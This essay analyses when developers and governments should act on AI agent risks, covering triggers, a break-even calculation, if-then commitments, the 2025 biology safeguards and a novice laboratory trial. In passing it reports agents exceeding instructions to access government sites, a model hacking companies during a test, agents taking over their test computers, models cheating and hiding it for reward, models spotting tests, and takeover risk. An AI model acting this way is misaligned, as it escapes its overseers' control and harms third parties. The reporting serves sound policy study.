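# Capability Tests or Deployment Evidence: When to Act on the Risks of AI Agents

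## What a trigger is, and how early warning trades against proof

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a terminal, with little or no human supervision. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent asked to repair a faulty program reads the files, edits them, runs the program, looks at the result and tries again, perhaps for hours. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to write, agents pose greater risks because they act on their own, so people have less opportunity to step in before a failure does harm.

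Developers and governments have several ways to limit that harm. The mildest is to require developers to record serious failures and report them to an authority. A stricter option is to restrict access. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how a developer can keep a new model to essential staff, or share it with a few trusted partners and cap their use. A developer can also delay release, which withholds the model from the public altogether. OpenAI delayed a model named GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its researchers voiced security concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The week before, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

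Such measures take time and staff. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a substantial delay in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. The company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

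A trigger is an observation that people agree on in advance, or accept at the time, as the reason to take a protective measure. The trigger for OpenAI's training pause was the disclosed behaviour of its agents. Anthropic's delay had no trigger, by Amodei's account. He said that no specific incident or concern lay behind it, only a wish "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). In the same essay, Amodei proposes a legal trigger. The law would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

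The reason to agree on a trigger beforehand is that people who find a risk often fail to act on it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) compares this failure to banking before the 2008 crisis and proposes a remedy based on Basel III, the international rules that followed, which require banks with riskier assets to hold more capital. Under this proposal, faster growth in a model's capabilities would automatically trigger stronger safeguards. Developers make similar promises voluntarily through if-then commitments, in which they agree to adopt a stated safeguard if a model reaches a stated capability. But people who set a trigger early do so with little knowledge and may set it in the wrong place.

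### Three kinds of signal

A hypothetical agent books business trips and pays with a company card. Before launch, the developer gives it a dummy card and 100 practice bookings, and counts how often it gets round the spending limit. This is a capability test, a controlled measurement of what a model can do, separate from its ordinary use. Some months after launch, adoption figures show that 4,000 firms have connected the agent to their cards and 1,000 of them let it pay without anyone's approval. The agent then buys sixty non-refundable tickets to the wrong city for one firm, which is an incident. If the bank had blocked the payment, it would have been a near miss, an event that did no serious harm but could foreseeably have done so.

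Deployment evidence is what people observe once a system is in real use, and consists of adoption figures and incidents. An adoption figure measures exposure, meaning how many people and systems the agent can affect, with what permissions and under how much supervision. The thousand firms that dropped the approval step therefore matter more for exposure than the other three thousand. An adoption figure alone doesn't show whether the agent is dangerous.

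A trigger can draw on any of these signals. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats a model's capabilities as the most important indicator for developers, but adds outside indicators such as a rise in the use of language models for cybercrime. Some laws and policies use the amount of computing power that went into training. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats this only as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, and uses capability thresholds as the trigger. Computing power used in training has since become a poorer guide because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers.

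### Lead time, evidential strength and two ways to be wrong

Lead time is the time between a signal and the harm it concerns. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) defines it as the moment of danger minus the moment of the alarm, so a positive number means the alarm came first. The researchers tracked language models through further training and tried to predict when a measure of misbehaviour would cross 6%. In the 24 runs where both the real and the predicted crossing occurred, the alarm came early in four, at the same step in sixteen and late in four, so the median lead time was zero. A monitor can therefore be quite accurate and still leave no time to act.

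An incident has negative lead time for the harm it consists of, but it can have positive lead time for a larger harm of the same kind, which is why near misses are worth recording. The public's lead time starts only when it learns of the incident, which may be long after it happens. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists Google's disclosure on 18 September 2026 that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies the previous May during a cybersecurity test. Google disclosed this after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*.

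Evidential strength is how much a signal should change a reasonable person's estimate of the probability of serious harm. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the signal if the danger is real divided by the probability of seeing it if the danger is not. For example, a test that flags 60% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones has a likelihood ratio of 3. A test that flags both groups equally often has a ratio of 1, so a flag from it is no evidence of danger, even if the behaviour it found is frightening.

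Earlier warning tends to come with weaker evidence, even among capability tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can compare a new model with older ones on automated benchmarks within days. Testing whether the model removes a specific obstacle to serious harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. The most realistic tests simulate much of a threat from end to end, for instance by giving biology novices a long technical task with and without the model's help, and they take so many resources that developers may not be able to run them for every model. The Frontier Model Forum calls it "fundamentally difficult" to turn even these results into a number for real-world risk.

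A false alarm is a trigger that sets off costly measures against a harm that would not have occurred. In a missed alarm, the harm was coming but no signal set off the measures. Capability tests can miss a danger because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous capability may stay hidden until release. Incident records can miss harms that have never happened before, so an empty record is weak evidence that such harms won't occur. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how to identify events without historical precedent when incident databases are unrepresentative.

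False alarms are also hard to recognise at the time. In the training experiment, all five readings counted as false positives were early warnings from runs that later crossed the danger line. Protective measures make false alarms even harder to recognise, because a measure that works prevents the harm that would have shown the alarm was right. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra may have prevented serious harm or very little, and outsiders have no experiment that would show which.

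### A break-even calculation

Deciding how strong a signal must be before someone should act on it is a case of what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates the dilemma.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, meaning that harm of size L will follow if nobody acts. Protective measures cost C. Taking them now prevents a share e of the harm. The alternative is to wait until events show whether the danger is real and take the measures only if it is, which prevents a smaller share, w.

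Acting now costs C whatever the truth turns out to be, and the unprevented part of the harm still arrives if the danger is real. The expected loss is

C + pL(1 − e).

Waiting costs nothing if the danger is not real. If it is, the decision-maker pays C late and suffers the larger remainder, so the expected loss is

p[C + L(1 − w)].

Acting now is better when the first expression is smaller than the second. Taking pC and pL(1 − e) from both sides leaves C(1 − p) on the left and pL(e − w) on the right, and dividing through gives

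p/(1 − p) > C / (L(e − w)).

The left side is the odds that the danger is real. The right side is the money a false alarm wastes, divided by the harm that delay allows if the alarm is correct. We set L = 100, C = 5 and e = 0.8, and vary only w, the share of the harm that late measures can still prevent.

| w | C / (L(e − w)) | Break-even p | Likelihood ratio that lifts a 5% estimate to break-even |
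|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5/70 | about 7% | about 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 5/30 | about 14% | about 3.2 |
| 0.75 | 5/5 | 50% | 19 |

If late measures work almost as well as early ones, it is better to wait until the danger is 50% likely before acting, but if they are nearly useless, a 7% chance is enough to justify acting.

Suppose a decision-maker starts at a probability of 5%, and a new model then fails the test with the likelihood ratio of 3. Odds of 1 to 19 become 3 to 19, a probability of 13.6%. This is just below the break-even point of 14.3% in the middle row and well above the one in the top row. In the middle row, the expected losses are nearly the same, at 7.7 for acting and 7.5 for waiting. In the top row, they are 7.7 and 13.0. Two people can therefore accept the same test result and agree on p but disagree about whether to act, because one thinks the damage can mostly be contained later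 and the other does not.

The calculation also shows that a sensible policy can produce many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the test flags 30 of them along with 190 of the 950 harmless ones. If late measures would prevent only a tenth of the harm, it is right to act on all 220 flags, even though 190 are false alarms. A high number of false alarms therefore does not by itself show that a trigger is bad. The test also misses 20 dangerous models, and no adjustment of the threshold will find them.

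This reasoning assumes that waiting settles the question, and does so early enough for late measures to be worth taking (at w = 0.1 they are, since they save 10 and cost 5). It also assumes that the decision-maker cares only about the average outcome; someone who especially fears ruin would act at a lower p. Finally, someone has to estimate p, and critics who regard AI as a normal technology doubt that anyone can do this for harms without precedent.

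### What the calculation leaves out

The cost C in the example covers the price of the measures, but delaying a model also does harm by keeping it from hospitals, programmers and security teams. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes a prominent objection to precaution, that it gives up the gains from new technology and fails a cost-benefit test. If forgone benefits raise C from 5 to 15, the break-even point in the middle row rises from 14% to 33%. Competition can also raise the break-even point. Bengio and colleagues observe that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. If users switch to a rival's equally dangerous agent, early measures prevent less harm. Lowering e from 0.8 to 0.6 to reflect this also raises the break-even point from 14% to 33%.

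The complexity paper replies that L, the harm to weigh against C, is much larger than the first failure suggests when an AI system connects to critical infrastructure, because a failure there can spread into other systems that people depend on for their safety. In such settings, it argues, cost-benefit analysis can itself favour precaution, and regulators may need to act on interim test results before the final ones arrive. This seems right, but it justifies early action only for agents with that kind of connection, and not for an agent that can only draft emails.

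The decision also recurs, because developers release models several times a year. Mistakes accumulate, and people may ignore the next alarm from an authority that has already raised 190 false ones. But repetition also lets people gather evidence in stages. If a second, independent test with a ratio of 3 takes another week, and the danger is months away, the test is worth running, because a second failure would raise the probability to 32%. Independence is hard to achieve, though. Two tests by one developer, built on the same idea of what an attack looks like, will tend to make the same errors, so the second adds much less evidence than this calculation assumes.

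The calculation's most important omission is that it considers only one measure, with a fixed cost that can't be recovered. Suppose the decision-maker can lift the measure once the danger proves unreal and recover most of its cost, so that a false alarm wastes 1 instead of 5. The numerator becomes 1, because only the unrecoverable cost of a false alarm counts. The break-even point in the middle row then drops to about 3%, and the 5% estimate justifies acting before anyone runs a test. Logging what agents do, requiring human approval for payments, and limiting a model to trusted partners for a month are reversible in this way, but permanent bans and expensive specialised infrastructure are not.

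Firms deciding whether to adopt AI have a similar middle course. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares full deployment, waiting, and a limited pilot that provides knowledge while keeping the later choice open. It also warns, drawing on earlier work on investment, that a sequence of decisions is an option only if there is a credible right to choose later, a bounded downside and a real decision still to make. A gradual release meets these conditions when the developer can withdraw the model, but not when the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because nobody can recall them. The Frontier Model Forum adds that reversible deployment helps mainly with risks that grow continuously, and much less with sudden, severe harm that comes without warning.

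### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

The idea that irreversible choices deserve special treatment comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, found that in certain important cases, uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs itself lowers the activity's net benefits, which generally justifies some restriction. Claude Henry reached a related result in the same year. Economists call the quantity involved quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

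The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the value of waiting with a forest that its owner can preserve or clear for farming. Clearing is irreversible, while preserving leaves both choices open until the owner learns whether the forest holds, for example, valuable genetic information. In the OECD's invented figures, if it does, preserving the forest yields a total of 320 and clearing it late yields 140. If it does not, preserving yields 60, so the owner clears it for 140. An owner who commits to either course today gives up the chance to pick the better one. Waiting has this advantage only when the outcome is uncertain, a choice is irreversible and the owner can learn more in the meantime.

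Waiting means different things in this example and in the debate over AI agents. For the forest's owner, waiting is the cautious choice because it leaves the trees standing. People who advise policymakers to wait for better evidence about agents usually mean that release should go ahead in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher's argument favours whichever course keeps more choices open, which depends on the facts and need not be waiting in this second sense. The OECD makes this point about global warming, where cutting emissions has unrecoverable costs and delay allows irreversible warming to build up. In the break-even formula, the unrecoverable part of C is the irreversible cost of acting, and L(e − w) is the irreversible loss from not acting.

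Later work has made the argument more modest. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) concludes that the prospect of learning more leads to greater caution now, regardless of what the information is like, only for a restricted class of preferences. The OECD also cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuation of the forest right. If the same holds for agents, most of the argument should be about p, L and w, and people who appeal to irreversibility still need to estimate them.

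In the forest, and in the calculation above, we learn the truth by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes this from learning by doing, where scaling a technology up reveals its effects. Learning by doing is dangerous when scaling is irreversible, but waiting delays the gains. The paper proposes a speed limit, a cap on how far a firm may scale the technology in each period, which the regulator revises as information arrives. In the paper's model, this cap gives the best guaranteed result against firms that know more than the regulator or do not bear the full harm, and it is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. The proof assumes the regulator can observe how far the firm has scaled at every step. Regulators currently have little way of observing this for agents running inside a developer's own systems.

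## The precautionary position, and the biology safeguards of 2025

Some researchers and companies want protective measures to start when a model does well on a test of dangerous capabilities, before it has harmed anyone. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some of the harms that AI could cause are irreversible.
2. Good safeguards take months to build.
3. Models gain capabilities faster than researchers can gather evidence of harm.
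4. Anyone who waits for proof of danger will therefore start building safeguards too late.

These are reasons to think that w, the share of the harm that late measures can still prevent, is small. In the break-even calculation, a small w justified acting even on a danger that was unlikely.

The point about irreversibility comes from a comparison with older industries such as airlines and nuclear power, which became safer by learning from accidents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that this may not work for AI, because an AI-assisted biological attack, for example, could do global or permanent damage and leave no chance to apply the lessons. The argument covers fewer harms than people sometimes assume, though. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives the contrasting case of fraud,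 where a first wave of AI-assisted attacks would push banks to spend more on detection, which could shrink the problem before it did overwhelming damage. The case for precaution is much stronger where society can't adjust in this way.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, published an essay by a researcher who co-authored the laboratory trial described below. The researcher estimates that the filters companies now use to block weapons-related requests took teams of engineers months to develop. According to the essay, early use improves a filter, because developers learn from stress tests and customer complaints which legitimate scientific questions it wrongly blocks.

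AI capabilities seem to advance faster than evidence about their risks. Bengio and colleagues report that agents can now reliably finish some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, while evidence about risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. This mismatch creates what they call the evidence dilemma, but they recommend no policy in response. Advocates of precaution recommend acting early, because they consider entrenching an ineffective measure a smaller risk than waiting for stronger evidence. That judgment is more plausible for a software filter that a company can adjust next month than for a law, which is harder to change.

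### If-then commitments, and how early the alarm should sound

If-then commitments put this position into practice. By December 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a detailed set, but Karnofsky observed that none explained how it had chosen its thresholds. He called a capability that triggers a commitment a tripwire, and proposed criteria for choosing one. Someone must be able to describe a plausible route from the capability to harm, and the damage must be very large even after society responds. He looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The safeguards must also be hard enough to need preparation, since developers can adopt an easy fix as soon as a risk looks even somewhat plausible. One of his six candidate tripwires is the ability to advise a non-expert on producing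 and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.

Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For the weapons tripwire, a model would have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making such a weapon. Developers can then design tests that are easier to run and that measure skills the limit eval requires. A model that fails these tests would very likely fail the limit eval too. A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless in practice, but developers would have no practical test left to show this. Karnofsky thinks they should then assume a strong possibility of danger and accept burdensome safeguards.

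In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director Painter (2025) argues that sceptics have no reason to object to if-then commitments. If dangerous capabilities are far away, he points out, the condition is never met and the commitment requires nothing. This is attractive, but it depends on the quality of the test, because a test that flags harmless models leads to safeguards being required even when the sceptics are right.

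The alarm also has to sound before the model becomes dangerous. Stelling and colleagues ask companies to set thresholds with a safety margin, because dangerous capabilities can arrive unexpectedly. How wide should the margin be? Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 80 points on some test, and scores rise by 3 points a month. The developer tests every two months and needs four months to build safeguards. Its testers also get 5 points less out of the model than a determined user would. A model that scores just below the alert threshold can improve for two months before the next test and for four more while engineers build the safeguards. The threshold therefore has to be

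80 − 5 − 3 × (2 + 4) = 57.

If scores rise twice as fast, the threshold drops to 39, and many harmless models will trigger false alarms. If the developer has already built the safeguards and can switch them on at once, the threshold in the original case rises to 69. Building safeguards early is therefore one way to reduce false alarms, which is a better argument for it than general caution.

Companies' actual commitments are much less exact than this. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores measure written promises, not conduct, but outsiders will often be unable to tell whether a company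 has crossed its own line.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a different kind of margin. It required stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Under this "cannot rule out" standard, missing evidence counts in favour of safeguards. The standard suits capability tests, which can show that a model is able to do something but can't easily show that nobody could get the model to do it.

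The standard stops separating dangerous models from harmless ones once developers can't rule out danger for any new model, because every model then sets off the trigger. Painter, a prominent advocate of capability thresholds, saw this coming in early 2025. METR had spent months devising AI research tasks that take human experts eight hours, and models already did about as well as the experts did in their first two hours. He expected that developers would soon struggle to show that their models lacked dangerous capabilities for almost any threat, and suggested that some commitments might have to use other conditions, including deployment evidence such as usage figures and incident reports.

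### The argument against demanding strong evidence first

Opponents of early measures often say AI policy should be evidence-based. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, he said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is indispensable but object to a standard of proof so high that governments can't pass the rules that would produce the evidence.

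They argue that the existing evidence is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problem and never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure, so a model's openly biased statements get more attention than its subtler associations. A good safety record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes were one reason engineers neglected safety warnings.

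Casper and colleagues also question the motives behind calls for more evidence. They note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation, and that a well-known 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy did not list the company ties of five of its seventeen authors. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't show that the article is wrong. The historical examples show that a call for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, but because the dangers of tobacco and climate change were real, they can't show whether people who make such a call about AI are mistaken.

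Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label requirement is process. They concede that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing knowledge. They list fifteen process rules, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one, a government institute for AI.

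Casper and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that the rules would burden developers. They reply that the rules mostly require documents, and that the largest companies had already promised to do much of the work. The second is that the information would lead to stricter regulation later. They reply that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive, and that evidence-based policy is supposed to work this way.

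The two sides therefore disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. The 2024 article called for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy, and Casper and colleagues largely accept that. Both sides could support incident reporting now. But the case for gathering evidence does not by itself justify restricting a model because of a test result. Anyone who wants such a restriction still has to show that acting later would be much worse.

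### What Anthropic and OpenAI switched on in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections that none of its earlier models had carried. These protections, called AI Safety Level 3, were meant to guard against the use of its models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explains that its previous model had not needed them but that it expected models in the near future to come closer to the threshold. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed them either, but it wanted to test and refine them before they became necessary.

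The most visible protection was a set of classifiers, smaller programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers as they appear and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers. It put more than 100 security controls in place to keep anyone from stealing the model's weights and running it without any protection. One of them limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that copying something as large as a model would take long enough for staff to notice.

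OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser, run code in a terminal and read files in a user's connected accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classifies it as "High" in biology and chemistry, a level OpenAI defines as being able to give a novice meaningful help in creating severe biological harm. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this and described its choice as precautionary. It also warned that its tests gave only a lower bound on the model's abilities. Fortune (2025) quoted a member of OpenAI's staff who was not certain the danger was real, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without the safeguards. These included refusing suspicious requests and sending some of them to experts for review. OpenAI later used almost the same words about the reasoning version of GPT-5.

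Both companies acted when they did because they could no longer take reassurance from their models doing worse than biologists on biology tests. According to METR, by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

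*Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works on nuclear and biological security, praised OpenAI's classification as an example for other developers. The decisions also had fairly small downsides. Neither company withheld its model. Anthropic reported moderate extra computing costs and admitted that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions, but it could loosen or remove them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. A measure this easy to reverse needs little evidence, so "cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for switching on a filter, though not for a permanent ban.

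### The laboratory trial

Good evidence on whether novices could use these models in a laboratory arrived in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic's decision. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI tools, and the other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off.

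For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked four hours a day in a real laboratory. Their tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught them techniques or told them which materials to pick from the inventory. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The preregistered main endpoint was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

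| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The group with AI did slightly worse, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Almost everyone in both groups failed, which made the trial much less informative than the researchers had planned. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

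The completion counts, four out of 77 and five out of 76, are weak evidence about whether AI access helps. They are about 2.6 times as likely if AI access makes no difference as if it doubles the completion rate, when each hypothesis is given the underlying rate that fits the data best. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put 28% on the doubling, which is a real change from 50% but far from ruling it out.

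The researchers also combined the trial's five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimate that, for a typical task of this kind, AI access multiplied novices' success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely to succeed) to 2.62. Under the model, the probability that AI access raises the success rate is 85.5%.

The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. In DNA assembly, however, the models often recommended wrong sequences and reagents, and novices could not spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

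The trial neither refutes nor confirms the concern that led Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict their models. A sceptic could point to the lack of measurable help with the whole workflow, and a supporter of the safeguards to the help with many of the steps. But the trial had too little statistical power to settle the question, and its interval includes both no effect and a substantial one. Because the classifiers were off, the trial measured how much an unprotected model helps, which is the right quantity for judging whether protection was needed. It provides no information about how well the protection works.

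The trial's conditions also differed from those of a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, which made the work easier than it would be for someone starting alone. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A patient attacker might learn to get more out of the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case. METR's essay adds that the trial covers only one threat, a novice doing laboratory work, and that a study of expert teams would be much harder to run.

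The trial also can't show that the companies decided badly, because they couldn't have known its result in 2025. But it should change how much weight people give to the tests that prompted the decisions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices used models of the same generation, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, to work on computer-based biology problems for up to thirteen hours. They beat expert scores on several of the problem sets. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, they were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. That ratio isn't directly comparable with the trial's 1.42 because the two measure different things. Still, similar models helped far more with computer-based problems than with laboratory work, so judging the danger from computer-based tests alone would have overestimated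 it.

METR's essay reports that the trial led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* adds that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. They also predicted that if a future trial showed a fivefold gain, the probability of a human-caused outbreak would double. They expected the risk to rise much less than laboratory performance, since an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

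The obvious next step is to repeat the trial with newer models. METR's essay proposes running one every six months and puts the cost of the first at $1.9 million, which is little for this industry. Staffing was harder, as four people worked on the first for more than a year. By October 2026 nobody appeared to have published a randomized laboratory trial of novices with that year's models. The newer evidence comes from other kinds of test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments and at laboratory-automation tasks. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make fewer of the sequence-analysis mistakes that held their participants back. The 1.42 estimate is for mid-2025 models and is probably too low for the models people use now.

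The sequence supports the claim that evidence lags behind capability. Developers launched four new frontier models during the eight weeks of laboratory work, and another six months passed before the results appeared. METR's essay accepts this delay where a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying result, but not for releases that nobody can roll back.

### The position in late 2026

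By 2026 it was becoming normal to be unable to rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its capability thresholds, but said that this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It promised a report on the risk of sabotage by the model itself for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The company was moving from test results that decide the matter to written arguments that readers have to judge.

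Also in February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) attributes the change to competition. Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Early proposals for such policies included similar reasoning. Painter described an escape clause for a developer who believes that rivals' models already make the world dangerous, and that stopping alone would not reduce the risk and might add to it. The developer could continue, but it would have to tell the authorities that the overall risk had become intolerable and call for the state to intervene.

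The competition argument, which lowered e in the break-even calculation, is serious. It applies much more to pausing than to filters, since a company can filter its own model whatever its rivals do. Stelling and colleagues pointed out a drawback of the argument in 2025. If each company judges its risks relative to its competitors, all of them can lower their standards together without any breaking a promise. Anthropic can still choose to stop, as it did when it put off a training run on 30 November, but outsiders no longer have a stated condition under which it must.

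Amodei responded to the competition problem in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Outside evaluators would help with the vagueness that Stelling and colleagues found, because they could see how a company applies a subjective threshold. But they can't slow a rival down, which is what the legal trigger Amodei was proposing by late November is meant to do.

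Paul Christiano co-invented the training method that made ChatGPT possible, led safety work at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In three public lectures in November 2026, speaking for himself, he argued that there is a high risk of AI systems taking over from humans within three years. He would put the chance at roughly 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real probability is much lower, but considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

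Much of his evidence is about how models behave. He argues that they increasingly cheat and lie to get the high scores that training rewards. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat less visibly. He compares the course of the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents took over the computers running their own test, to the early stages of a takeover, though the agents did not see humans as obstacles. He thinks AI companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management they would need to stop later, when stopping would matter most.

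Like the case for the 2025 safeguards, this is an argument for preparing early. But a general slowdown would cost far more than a filter and be harder to reverse, and Christiano wouldn't wait for a threshold, since he thinks the warning signs are already here. For someone who accepts even odds of disaster, almost any cost is justified, because C only has to be smaller than L(e − w), the extra harm that early action prevents. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the probability. Christiano says that he has no quantitative model for it and no comparable past events, and that any number is somebody's subjective opinion. Critics who regard AI as a normal technology agree with him about that, and conclude that governments shouldn't base costly policy on such numbers.

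## The normal-technology position, and how its authors revised it in 2026

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, are prominent critics of costly policies based on subjective probabilities. They set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan calls threats to human existence a valid worry. But he expects AI's large effects to take decades, because so much has to happen before a better model changes the world. In the break-even calculation, this amounts to claiming that w is large for most harms, since people will see trouble coming in time to prevent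 much of it.

### From capability to impact

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into stages. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, and companies turn them into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and adoption spreads through society, which can require new working habits, new kinds of organisation and new laws. Each stage has its own speed limit. Electric power barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their factories around production lines and reorganised the work.

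Progress is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allows more realistic practice, but this took over two decades because nobody could safely test, at scale, cars that drove badly.

Test results can also mislead. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during validation it had partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made.

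If AI affects society in this way, no test score marks the moment when a model becomes dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in another 2025 essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, that AI won't change society abruptly when it reaches a particular level of ability. They restate their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), arguing that AI does good and harm when people deploy it, not when developers build it, so society has many chances to intervene and needn't worry as much about how fast capabilities grow.

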